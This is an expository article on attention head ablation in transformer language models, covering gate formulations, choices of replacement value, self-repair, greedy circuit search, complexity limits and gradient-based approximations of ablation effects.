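# Gradient and soft-gate approximations to attention head ablation in large models

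## What does it mean to ablate an attention head?

Attention head ablation is a method for finding which parts of a language model produce a given behaviour. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which parallel units called attention heads move information between tokens (words or pieces of words). Researchers ablate a head by replacing its output with a value that removes its normal contribution. They then run the model again and measure how much the model's output changes. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse engineer the computations inside trained networks.

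Early studies tried to explain what a head does by reading its attention pattern, a grid of weights showing how much the head draws on each token. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe how this approach lost support because very different patterns could yield the same prediction, and deleting the tokens with the highest weights often changed little. Ablation gives causal evidence because it intervenes on the model, but it requires a rerun for every head tested. Gradient estimates and adjustable gates reduce that computation by approximating ablation, so their quality depends on what exactly they approximate.

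### Inside an attention layer

A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the path through the stack as a residual stream, a running sum with one vector per token position. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result to it. Within each layer, attention heads carry information between positions, and then a small feed-forward network, the MLP, works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then turns the logits into probabilities.

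GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model from OpenAI released in 2019, is the standard test model in this research. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, or 144 heads.

A head works in three steps. It multiplies the stream at each position $j$ by a matrix $W_V$ to get a value vector $v_j$. For each position $i$, it then takes a weighted sum of value vectors, $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, where the weights $A_{ij}$ are the attention pattern. Finally, it multiplies this result vector by an output matrix $W_O$ and adds the product to the stream. The result vector is short, often 64 or 128 numbers, while the product has the full width of the stream, which is 768 in GPT-2 small.

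Software usually performs the last step for all heads of a layer at once, by stacking their result vectors and multiplying the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this equals a sum. Cut the large matrix into blocks, one per head, and

$$W_O\,[r_1; r_2; \dots; r_H] = \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^h\, r_h .$$

Each head supplies one term, and a researcher can take a term away without touching the others in the same layer. (Heads in later layers will still react, because their input has changed.) Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, did this by placing a mask variable, 1 or 0, in front of every term. The general form has a gate $m_h$ and a replacement value $a_h$:

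$$\text{Attn}(x) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^h\,\big[\,m_h\, r_h(x) + (1-m_h)\,a_h\,\big].$$

The head's output is intact when $m_h = 1$ and replaced by $a_h$ when $m_h = 0$. Michel and colleagues' masks are the case $a_h = 0$. The formula also accepts values in between, so at $m_h = 0.5$ the layer gets an even blend of the real output and the replacement. Such blends never occur in ordinary use, but allowing them makes the model's output a smooth function of the gates, which gradient methods need.

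### Why the gate sits before the output projection

The gate in this formula acts on $r_h$, before the projection. Since each block $W_O^h$ is linear, scaling the product $W_O^h r_h$ would have the same effect when $a_h = 0$, but standard code computes only the sum of these products, not each head's product separately. Each channel of that sum combines contributions from all the heads. In GPT-2 small, zeroing the first 64 of the 768 output channels therefore removes a small part of all twelve heads' contributions and leaves most of head 0's in place.

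The mistake is easy to make and produces no error message. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found it in an existing code base and measured its effect on a copying task. The prompt gives four words and then repeats the first three, and the model should supply the fourth. Huang ablated each of the 144 heads of GPT-2 small in both ways and recorded the fall in the log-probability of the correct word. The correlation between the two sets of effects was 0.057, and the five most important heads under one method did not overlap with the top five under the other. On the smaller DistilGPT2, the correlation was 0.001 and there was again no overlap. Both models come from one family, but the algebra behind the failure holds for any transformer that mixes its heads through a shared output matrix.

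Recent work ablates heads in the correct place. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) substitutes a mean activation immediately before the output projection. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) zeroes slices of the projection's input. It calculates the width of each slice from the input's actual size and the number of attention heads, so the method also works for grouped-query models, where several heads share keys and values. Ablating before the projection also helps when the replacement value is learned. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that a constant placed after the projection could write into directions of the residual stream that the head itself can never reach. A constant placed before the projection avoids this problem and, in GPT-2 small, has a twelfth as many numbers to learn.

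### The exact effect and the metric

Choose a metric $M$, average it over a set of prompts, and the exact effect of head $h$ is

$$\Delta_h = M(\text{all gates } 1) - M(m_h = 0,\ \text{all other gates } 1).$$

For a loss, where higher is worse, researchers subtract the original model's loss from the ablated model's, so a positive number still means that removing the head hurts performance. "Exact" means only that researchers measured the effect by running the ablated model. The number still depends on the metric, the prompts and the replacement value.

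Much of the literature measures effects on one small task, indirect object identification (IOI). The model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) introduced the task and gave a detailed account of the heads that GPT-2 small uses to solve it. The paper's metric is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Across 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of 3.56 and gives the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

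The logit difference suits ablation because the residual stream is a sum and the metric is close to linear in it, apart from a final normalisation step. A head that writes one unit in favour of "Mary" therefore adds about one unit to the logit difference, whatever the other heads do. Probabilities lack this property. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Accuracy is even less suitable because it changes only when the top answer does. GPT-2 small scored 0.0% on Huang's arithmetic prompts, so no ablation could lower its accuracy.

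The logit difference can also mislead, because it rises both when the right answer's logit goes up and when the wrong answer's logit goes down. An intervention that merely damages a model leaning towards the wrong answer can therefore look like an improvement. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the individual logits too. When the whole output distribution matters, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the intact and the ablated model's predictions, which counts any change, whether a probability rises or falls.

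### One head, several heads, and a set on its own

Researchers can measure how much a behaviour degrades when they ablate one head, or several heads together. They can also ablate everything except a set of heads and test whether that set still produces the behaviour. These three tests often give conflicting results.

Removing a single attention head tends to have little effect. Michel and colleagues removed each of the 96 self-attention heads in a translation model's encoder in turn, and only 8 removals changed translation quality by a statistically significant amount, half of them for the better. They concluded that most heads are redundant *given the rest of the model*. Because each head was tested with all the others present, this result does not imply that the heads could all be removed together.

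Joint ablation, the removal of several heads at once, can lower performance by more than the sum of the losses from removing each head alone. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports an example in a transformer with 16 heads in its first layer. The intact model scored 0.843 on a probe task. Removing any one of four chosen heads lowered the score to between 0.596 and 0.831, and removing all four lowered it to 0.151. The separate losses add up to 0.366, but the joint loss is 0.692, nearly twice as much. Removing four other heads from the same layer left the score at 0.847, so the number of heads removed does not explain the drop.

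Redundancy can also hide the importance of a whole group of heads. Wang and colleagues identified three "name mover" heads in GPT-2 small, which copy the right name to the output. When they ablated all three together, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that had not been copying the name began to do so. Heimersheim and Nanda compare such arrangements to logic gates. Ablating one component at a time reveals both components if the behaviour needs A *and* B, but reveals neither if A *or* B is enough.

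Testing whether a set of heads is sufficient takes a separate experiment, in which the gates for heads in the set stay at 1 and all other gates go to 0. Interpretability researchers call such a set a circuit, and its faithfulness is how closely it then reproduces the full model. Wang and colleagues' circuit of 26 heads kept 87% of the logit difference. But a sufficient circuit is not necessarily complete. A smaller circuit that left out the backup heads and the heads that push against the right answer was about as faithful, although the full model uses both groups.

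Michel and colleagues also removed all but the best head from one layer at a time. In BERT, a language model they had tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, this did not significantly reduce accuracy for any layer. In the translation model, it caused a large drop for one layer, the last of those connecting the output text to the input text. The model's BLEU score, a measure of translation quality, fell by 13.56 points from 36.05.

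### What to put in the head's place

Zero is the simplest replacement value, but also the hardest to justify. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls it "an arbitrary value to the model", since nothing in training makes a zero output mean that the head is absent. A head's result can be split into an average and a variation around it, $r_h(x) = \mu_h + \delta_h(x)$. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation keeps $\mu_h$ and removes only $\delta_h(x)$. The average can matter because later layers may rely on it as a fixed offset. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy in practice.

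Mean ablation requires choosing which prompts to average over. For IOI, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names, because every IOI sentence repeats a name and an average over those sentences would have preserved the information that a name was repeated. Zero ablation can still be a reasonable choice. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of heads in reasoning models, kept zero ablation after the mean-ablation variants it tested often barely separated one group of heads from another. It treated the zero-ablation results as evidence only about complete removal.

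Resample ablation replaces the head's activation with one from another prompt, drawn at random from the same task. Counterfactual ablation, the common form of activation patching, uses a prompt chosen to match the original in everything except the information under study. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the procedure as three runs. The first uses a clean prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the second uses a corrupted prompt such as "The Colosseum is in". The third repeats one of these runs but replaces a component's activation with the one stored from the other run. Inserting a corrupted activation into the clean run ("noising") tests whether the head is necessary, and is an ablation in the sense of the gate formula. Inserting a clean activation into the corrupted run ("denoising") tests whether the head is enough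 to restore the answer.

Zhang and Nanda recommend building the corrupted prompt by swapping words rather than adding random noise to the input. Noise pushes the model into states it never met in training. On IOI, it made one helpful head look harmful. However, word swaps need prompts that line up token by token. "Paris is a city" and "Paris is not a city" do not line up, because the extra word shifts every later token.

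Li and Janson distinguish two ways that overwriting a head's result can hurt the model. *Deletion* removes information about the prompt. *Spoofing* inserts information that is false for this prompt or inconsistent with what the other components supply. Their example is a classifier with two possible inputs and two labels that depends wholly on one component. If the component's information is deleted, the sensible output is 50% for each label, which gives a loss of $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If the component's value is replaced with its value from the other input, the model puts all its probability on the wrong label and the loss is infinite, even though both interventions remove the same information.

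A measure of importance should count the deletion and leave out the spoofing. Their proposal, optimal ablation, therefore uses the constant that does the least harm:

$$a_h^* = \arg\min_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f(x;\, r_h \leftarrow a),\, f(x)\big),$$

where $f(x)$ is the intact model's prediction, $f(x;\, r_h \leftarrow a)$ is the prediction with $a$ in place of the head's result, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the divergence between the two. No other replacement that is independent of the prompt can give a smaller effect. The effect of a random replacement is an average over the effects of constants, and an average cannot fall below the minimum. There is no closed formula for $a_h^*$, so it has to come from gradient descent. In *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, the search starts at the mean and runs for up to 1,000 steps.

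Li and Janson compared six replacement values for all 144 heads and 12 MLPs of GPT-2 small on IOI, using KL divergence as the metric.

| Replacement value | Mean effect | Optimal-constant effect as a share of this effect (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean over task prompts | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resampled from another task prompt | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
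| Mean over contrasting prompts | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Counterfactual (matched contrasting prompt) | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, the optimal-constant effect is 11.1% of the zero-ablation effect. Li and Janson attribute the rest of the zero-ablation effect to spoofing. The two methods also rank components differently. Optimal ablation has a rank correlation of 0.907 with counterfactual ablation, compared with 0.590 for zero ablation, so a researcher who zeroes heads to find the ones that patching would find will often pick different ones.

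The correlation is measured against counterfactual ablation, which is itself open to doubt as a standard. A contrasting prompt shares most of its words with the original, so the inserted activation may still carry useful information, and it can also spoof. The two methods also agree less on the size of effects than the 88.9% suggests. The average counterfactual effect is more than eight times the average optimal one, so the methods must differ greatly on some components. Optimal ablation has its own weakness. It searches for the constant that keeps the loss low, so it may, as Li and Janson concede, bring out mechanisms that the model was not using for the task. The optimal effect is safest to read as a lower bound.

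The effect of the choice of replacement value seems to depend on how much of the model is ablated. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five heads most important for a set of school mathematics problems in Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 1,024 heads. Performance dropped by 40.6% with zeros and by 36.3% with means, a gap well within the spread between runs. Sufficiency tests ablate nearly everything, and there the replacement value can determine the result. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) used counterfactual replacements to find circuits made of connections between components. With means instead, two circuits for completing Python documentation, one in Gemma-3-1B and one in Llama-3.2-3B, scored 0.00, while a third, in Llama-3.2-1B, still scored 0.92.

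### Passes as the unit of cost

Forward and backward passes account for nearly all the compute these methods use. A forward pass runs the model once on a batch of prompts, from tokens to logits. A backward pass applies the chain rule from the metric back through the same layers, which gives the derivative of the metric with respect to every activation and gate at once. It needs the activations stored during a forward pass and, as a rule of thumb, takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass.

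Measuring a head's exact effect takes one forward pass with its gate at 0, plus an intact pass that all heads can share. Testing every head singly takes 145 forward passes per batch in GPT-2 small and 1,025 in Llama-3.1-8B. Patching adds one more, to store the activations on the contrasting prompts. Optimal constants take far more compute, since each component may need up to 1,000 forward and backward passes of training before its effect can be measured. The simple sweep is fast on a small model. Huang's whole GPT-2 pipeline, including the sweeps over all heads and a comparison with randomly drawn ones, finished in 199 seconds on an Apple M5 processor. But the compute grows in proportion to the number of components, and Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, judge that it can become prohibitive for the largest models. The gradient score that Michel and colleagues used to rank heads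 for removal needs one forward and one backward pass per batch, however many heads the model has.

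## Why is it hard to find the set of heads that matters?

Ablating the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers of 32 heads) one at a time is practical. But the heads' effects do not simply add up, so a researcher who wants the set behind a behaviour has to test sets. The model has 523,776 pairs of heads, about 178 million triples and $2^{1024}$ (about $1.8 \times 10^{308}$) subsets in all. Fixing the size of the set helps little. Even in GPT-2 small, there are about $3 \times 10^{28}$ ways to choose 26 heads, the size of Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit. Many studies work instead with the connections between components, which are far more numerous than heads. Li and Janson count 32,491 of them in GPT-2 small.

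### Subset selection as an optimisation problem

Write $m = (m_1, \dots, m_n)$ for the gates of all $n$ heads and $L(m)$ for the loss of the model under those gates, for instance the average divergence between its predictions and those of the intact model. The task is then

$$\min_{m \in \{0,1\}^n} \; L(m) + \lambda \sum_{h=1}^{n} m_h .$$

The second term adds $\lambda$ to the objective for every head kept, so at the best solution, removing any one kept head would raise the loss by at least $\lambda$. Li and Janson use this formulation for connections, with an extra penalty on circuits that spread over many components.

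Gradient descent normally solves large minimisation problems by taking small steps in the direction in which the function falls fastest. Small steps are impossible here because $L$ is defined only at the corners of an $n$-dimensional cube, where every gate is 0 or 1. The slope at a corner depends on nearby values, such as a gate of 0.99, where $L$ is undefined. Allowing blended gates extends $L$ to the rest of the cube, but there are many ways to blend. For example, the functions $m$ and $m^2$ are equal at 0 and at 1, but their slopes at $m = 1$ are 1 and 2. The slope therefore depends on the chosen blend as well as on the effect of turning a head fully off.

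The values at the corners may not help much either. Li and Janson point out that the losses of different subsets need not be related. If they were completely unrelated, testing every subset would be the only way to guarantee finding the best one. Trained models have more structure than that, but the effect of ablating even two heads together can differ from what ablating each one alone would suggest.

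### Two toy models

Suppose two toy models each have two heads, and each model's output $y$ is 1 when it performs a task and 0 when it fails. The heads in the first model are redundant, so either one is enough, while in the second model both are necessary.

| Gates $(m_1, m_2)$ | Redundant: $y = 1-(1-m_1)(1-m_2)$ | Cooperating: $y = m_1 m_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
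| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

When two heads are redundant, ablating either one alone leaves the output $y$ at 1, so each has an individual effect of 0. Ablating both lowers $y$ to 0, so their joint effect is 1. A researcher who removed every head with no individual effect would remove both and lose the behaviour.

When two heads cooperate, ablating either one takes $y$ from 1 to 0. The two single effects add up to 2, but the joint effect is only 1, because $y$ is already 0 after the first ablation. In this case, single ablations are enough to find the right heads, but adding their effects overstates the heads' joint contribution.

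The difference between the joint effect and the sum of the single effects is the *interaction* of the two heads. It is $+1$ in the redundant model and $-1$ in the cooperating one. Measuring all pairs would reveal both cases, but interactions can involve more than two heads. With three redundant heads, $y = 1-(1-m_1)(1-m_2)(1-m_3)$, so ablating any one or two of them has no effect, and only ablating all three shows that they matter. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, write the effect of any joint ablation exactly as a sum of interactions, one for every non-empty subset of the ablated heads. For 20 heads, the sum has more than a million terms.

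Applying the optimisation problem to the toy models, with $L = 1 - y$, reveals two more difficulties. For redundant heads and any penalty per head below 1, keeping either head alone is optimal, so there is no single "set of heads that matters". For cooperating heads with a penalty of 0.7 per head, the objective is 1.4 with both heads, 1.7 with one and 1.0 with neither. A search that removes one head at a time will stop with both heads in place, because removing either one raises the objective, even though removing both would lower it.

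### Heads that compensate for each other

In the IOI circuit, backup heads take over when the three name movers are ablated, which makes it a real case close to the redundant model. On Gong and colleagues' prompts, ablating the name movers changed the average logit difference, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Ablating them together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

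Gong and colleagues also prove that measurements on the intact model can be insufficient to identify the heads that matter. They construct a model with two heads that have the same activations, the same single-ablation effect and the same output derivative. One is irrelevant, while the other becomes important once certain other heads are removed. Any score based on those three quantities gives both heads the same value, so neither single ablation nor the gradient estimates that approximate it can distinguish them.

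Real backups are not perfectly dormant, but the scores still detect them poorly. Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 heads other than the name movers and calculated how often a backup ranked above a non-backup, where 0.5 is chance. Single ablation reached 0.603, and the best gradient-based score on the intact model reached 0.665. Ranking the heads by how much their ablation effect grew after the name movers were removed reached 0.941. When they first removed other trios of heads, matched for damage and depth, the figure fell to about 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of these particular heads rather than to damage in general. The method takes only about two forward passes per head for each batch, but researchers must already know which heads to remove first, so it can complete a circuit only after they have found part of it.

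This compensation, known as self-repair, also occurs outside IOI. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ablated whole attention layers during factual recall and found that another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and would have been an obvious explanation. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads on ordinary training text and found self-repair across model families and sizes. On average, it restored only part of a head's direct effect, but the amount varied greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeded what was lost. A fixed correction factor therefore can't recover a head's true contribution from the measured effect of ablating it alone.

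Some of this repair comes from heads that normally counteract other heads. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies a head in GPT-2 small that lowers a token's score when earlier layers predict it and it has already appeared in the text. If a researcher ablates the head that was copying the token, the suppression also disappears, which partly offsets the loss of the copying head's contribution. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of self-repair in one narrow task to this mechanism.

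*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) tracked the process in Pythia-410M, a small open model, as retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, were removed one at a time. Over the first ten removals, the backup response grew and copy suppression fell almost to zero. A model can release its suppression only once, so this source of repair runs out, and later removals may do more damage than the earlier ones suggest.

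In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the parts responsible for self-repair generally oppose the ablated part all along, and that the ablation releases them. To test this, they varied the signal from an important component in steps, from its normal value, through no signal, to its value for the opposite answer. If a backup switches on only after damage, its response should stay flat and then jump. In four chat models, 68 of the 81 downstream units they examined instead responded roughly linearly. On IOI, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach did the same, and all seven worked against the signal.

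The three remaining heads may be backups of the other kind, and Ahmad and colleagues accept that their data do not rule out other smooth curves. The dispute matters to someone searching for a circuit because the two kinds of compensating head look different in the intact model. A dormant head appears useless and an opposing head appears harmful, so a search that keeps only helpful heads will discard both.

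### Why the loss need not rise as heads are removed

Removing heads can lower the loss, which makes the search much harder. If removal could only raise the loss, then whenever keeping a given set of heads failed a test, keeping any smaller subset of them would fail too, and those subsets would not need testing.

Part of a model can outperform the full model when researchers measure loss against the correct answers. Li and Janson explain that training may give up some performance on one task to improve performance elsewhere, so a researcher who tests only that task can remove the part of the model that hurts it. Michel and colleagues found that removing some individual heads improved translation.

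When the loss is the divergence from the intact model's own predictions, removing the first head cannot lower it, because the intact model's divergence is zero, which is the minimum. Removing later heads still can. Suppose two heads cancel, so that the output is $y = m_1 - m_2$, where each $m_i$ is 1 if head $i$ is kept and 0 if it is removed. The intact output is 0. Removing either head changes the output to 1 or $-1$, and removing the other as well returns it to 0. Li and Janson note that the loss can fall as a circuit shrinks under every type of replacement value they considered.

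### Greedy search

The usual response to an intractable search is a greedy one, which makes one choice at a time and does not revisit it. The best-known example in this field is ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), an algorithm from Conmy and colleagues (2023). Li and Janson describe its steps:

1. Start with the whole model, split into components and the connections between them.
2. Take the next connection, ablate it along with everything removed so far, and measure how much the loss rises.
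3. If the rise is below a threshold, leave the connection out for good. Otherwise restore it.
4. Continue until every connection has had its turn.

One pass of ACDC needs a number of tests proportional to the number of connections, which makes it feasible, unlike a search over subsets. Because ACDC tests each connection in the partly ablated model, it can detect some interactions that testing each ablation alone would miss. For example, if two heads are redundant, a greedy search removes the first, then finds that the second has become essential and keeps it.

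Which of the two heads survives depends on the order of testing. A search that tests the IOI backups while the name movers are still in place will tend to discard the backups, whereas one that tests the name movers first may discard those instead. Either circuit could be faithful but would be incomplete. Small increases in loss can also add up. If each removal raises the loss by almost the threshold, 500 removals may raise it by almost 500 times the threshold.

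Greedy search can also stop far from the smallest circuit. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example with two binary inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and six components. The model combines the components with exclusive-or ($\oplus$), which gives 1 when an odd number of them are 1:

$$\underbrace{x_2}_{v_1} \oplus \underbrace{x_1}_{v_2} \oplus \underbrace{x_1}_{v_3} \oplus \underbrace{(x_1 \oplus x_2)}_{v_4} \oplus \underbrace{(x_1 \oplus x_2)}_{v_5} \oplus \underbrace{(x_2 \oplus x_2)}_{v_6} = x_2 .$$

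The components $v_2$ and $v_3$ cancel, as do $v_4$ and $v_5$, and $v_6$ is always 0, so the first component alone gives the right output. But removing one member of a cancelling pair changes the result, so a greedy search removes only $v_6$ and keeps the other five components, whatever order it tries them in.

Hadad and colleagues distinguish four meanings of a "minimal" circuit:

- A *quasi-minimal* circuit contains at least one component whose removal breaks it. A binary search finds one in a number of tests that grows with the logarithm of the model's size.
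- In a *locally minimal* circuit, removing any one component breaks it. Repeated greedy passes find one, with a number of tests that grows at most with the square of the size.
- In a *subset-minimal* circuit, no combination of components can go.
- A *cardinally minimal* circuit is the smallest that works.

They proved that one greedy pass reaches a subset-minimal circuit, though not necessarily the smallest one, if adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. They also constructed a test of faithfulness that has this property, but it requires formally verifying the circuit over a continuous range of inputs and replacement values. Their experiments used small image classifiers. Even when the guarantee covered only the range of inputs, and not the replacement values, finding a circuit took an average of 2,971 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.23 seconds for ordinary greedy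 search.

Greedy search can also miss smaller circuits in language models. For IOI in GPT-2 small, Li and Janson used learned masks, which adjust all the gates together by gradient descent, and found a circuit of 385 connections. The smallest circuit that ACDC, a greedy search, found with a similar loss had about twice as many.

### Why random subsets give noisy gradients

There is a way to use gradient descent without ever setting a gate between 0 and 1. Let each gate be on with probability $\theta_h$, independently of the others, and minimise the average loss over random subsets, $F(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{m \sim \theta}[L(m)]$. The penalty on size is easy to handle separately. Each model run still has every head fully on or off, but the average varies smoothly with the probabilities. Its slope also has a clear meaning:

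$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta_k} = \mathbb{E}\big[L(m \text{ with } m_k = 1) - L(m \text{ with } m_k = 0)\big].$$

This is the average change in loss from switching head $k$ on, taken over random settings of the other heads. Computing it directly would need a pair of runs for every head. The *score-function* estimator, which Li and Janson derive through importance sampling, gets an estimate for all heads from the same run:

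$$\hat g_k = L(m)\left(\frac{m_k}{\theta_k} - \frac{1-m_k}{1-\theta_k}\right).$$

The estimator multiplies the loss by $1/\theta_k$ if head $k$ is on and by $-1/(1-\theta_k)$ if it is off. Averaged over enough random subsets, the result equals the true slope. But every head's estimate uses the same total loss, which also depends on all the other heads.

A simple case shows how large the noise can be. Suppose that each of 1,024 heads changes the loss by the same amount $a$, that the effects add up, and that every gate is on with probability 1/2. The true slope for each head is $a$. The loss itself averages $512a$, so a single estimate is around $1{,}024a$ or $-1{,}024a$, depending on whether the head was on. Subtracting the average loss first, a standard remedy, makes the estimate

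$$\hat g_k = a\Big(1 + \sum_{j \neq k} s_k s_j\Big),$$

where $s_j$ is $+1$ if head $j$ is on and $-1$ if it is off. The 1 in the bracket is the signal. The sum contains 1,023 random signs and has a standard deviation of about 32. It takes about 1,000 runs to reduce the error to the size of the effect itself, and about 100,000 to reduce it to a tenth of the effect. By then, testing each head separately would have been cheaper. Gradient descent would also need new estimates after every update of the probabilities.

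Li and Janson found the same problem in practice. The estimates were poor, and most of the variation came from which *other* connections the sample included. Their method returns to blended gates, which introduce some bias but have much less noise.

### What complexity theory proves

A better algorithm might avoid these failures, but complexity theory limits how much better it could be in the worst case. An algorithm is considered efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which an efficient algorithm can check a proposed solution. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and none has an efficient algorithm unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The class $\Sigma_2^p$ contains problems that are probably even harder, because checking a solution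 can require ruling out counterexamples among exponentially many inputs.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, classified many versions of circuit discovery. They studied multilayer perceptrons (plain feed-forward networks like the MLPs inside a transformer) and treated each neuron as a component. In every problem below, the network $M$ is given.

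| Also given | Task | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| An input $x$ and a size $u$ | Find at most $u$ neurons that reproduce $M(x)$ on their own | NP-complete |
| A size $u$ | Find at most $u$ neurons that reproduce $M(x)$ on their own for every possible $x$ | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| An input $x$ and a size $u$ | Find at most $u$ neurons whose ablation changes $M(x)$ | NP-complete |
| An input $y$, a set of inputs $X$ and a size $k$ | Find at most $k$ neurons whose activations from $y$, patched into the run on any input in $X$, make the output $M(y)$ | NP-complete |
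| An input $x$, a set of neurons $H$ and a number $k$ | Decide whether $M(x)$ survives the ablation of any $k$ or fewer neurons in $H$ | coNP-complete |
| An input $x$ | Find neurons, however many, that reproduce $M(x)$ on their own, and one among them whose removal breaks this | Polynomial time |

(A coNP-complete problem is the mirror image of an NP-complete one: a single counterexample, easy to check, proves that the answer is no.)

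Adolfi and colleagues show that the first four problems stay hard even in networks with few layers. The smallest such sets are also hard to approximate under all five notions of approximation they considered. They argue that ACDC is well suited to the last problem in the table, the quasi-minimal one. Because ACDC runs in polynomial time, it is unlikely to solve the hard versions. They think this helps explain why its circuits are sometimes useful but often contain superfluous parts. They leave open whether there is an efficient way to find a subset-minimal circuit when its size does not matter.

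Related results concern sets of input features instead of internal components. Barceló, Monet and colleagues ask whether some set of at most $k$ features fixes a network's output whatever values the other features take (*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, 2020). Deciding this is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete for multilayer perceptrons but takes only polynomial time for a perceptron with no hidden layers. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues require the set to fix the output only with a given probability (*The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, 2019). That version is complete for $\mathrm{NP}^{\mathrm{PP}}$, another class thought to lie well beyond NP, because even checking one set involves counting over the possible values of the other features.

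*Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) studies the version of the problem closest to ablation with a constant. Features outside the chosen set take fixed baseline values, much as ablated heads take fixed replacement values. Finding the smallest set that preserves the prediction is NP-complete. Even guaranteeing a set within a factor of $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ of the smallest is NP-hard, for any $\varepsilon > 0$. Keeping all $n$ features already guarantees a factor of $n$, so unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can do much better in the worst case than keeping every feature.

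None of these theorems is about attention heads. Adolfi and colleagues point out that transformers contain multilayer perceptrons, so their results are relevant to searches for neurons in a transformer, but searching only among heads is a different problem. The theorems are also about the worst case. The proofs construct networks that encode logical puzzles to show that no efficient algorithm can handle every network, unless P = NP. They do not show that a network trained on text is one of the hard cases. Bassan and colleagues say that their limits do not directly apply to the running time of heuristic methods. Many NP-complete problems also have solvers that work well on the cases that arise in practice, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest using them.

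Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but they think the evidence so far is against it. They cite circuits that turn out to be unfaithful and methods whose results vary widely between tasks. This evidence shows that current heuristics often fail, but not that trained networks are hard cases. Li and Janson use gradient descent on a relaxed version of the problem. They hope that the best circuit is clear-cut and the loss reasonably well behaved, which would give gradient descent a chance of finding that circuit.

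## How can one backward pass estimate the effect of removing every head?

Li and Janson's search adjusts the gates over many steps. A method that needs much less compute uses the same blended gates but leaves them all at 1, which is the intact model. It measures the metric's slope with respect to each gate and assumes that the slope stays the same as the gate falls to 0. One backward pass gives the slopes for every head.

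### From a gate to a dot product

Write the blended output of head $h$ as $z_h = m_h r_h + (1-m_h)\,a_h$. As the gate moves from 1 to 0, $z_h$ moves in a straight line from the head's real output $r_h$ to the replacement value $a_h$. A first-order Taylor expansion around $m_h = 1$ predicts the metric at the end of that line:

$$M(m_h = 0) \;\approx\; M(m_h = 1) - \left.\frac{\partial M}{\partial m_h}\right|_{m_h=1}.$$

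The predicted change is minus the derivative because the gate moves by $-1$. The chain rule then replaces the gate with quantities that the model already computes. The derivative of $z_h$ with respect to $m_h$ is $r_h - a_h$. If $g_h$ is the gradient of the metric with respect to the head's output in the intact model, then

$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial m_h} = (r_h - a_h)\cdot g_h .$$

For zero ablation, $a_h = 0$ and the predicted change in the metric is $-\,r_h \cdot g_h$. The exact effect $\Delta_h$ is the intact metric minus the ablated one, so its estimate, $\hat\Delta_h = (r_h - a_h)\cdot g_h$, has the opposite sign. For a loss, the sign flips again. One gate controls a head's output at every token position, so the dot product also sums over positions.

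The estimate depends on blending in a straight line. With $m_h^2$ in place of $m_h$, every estimate would double.

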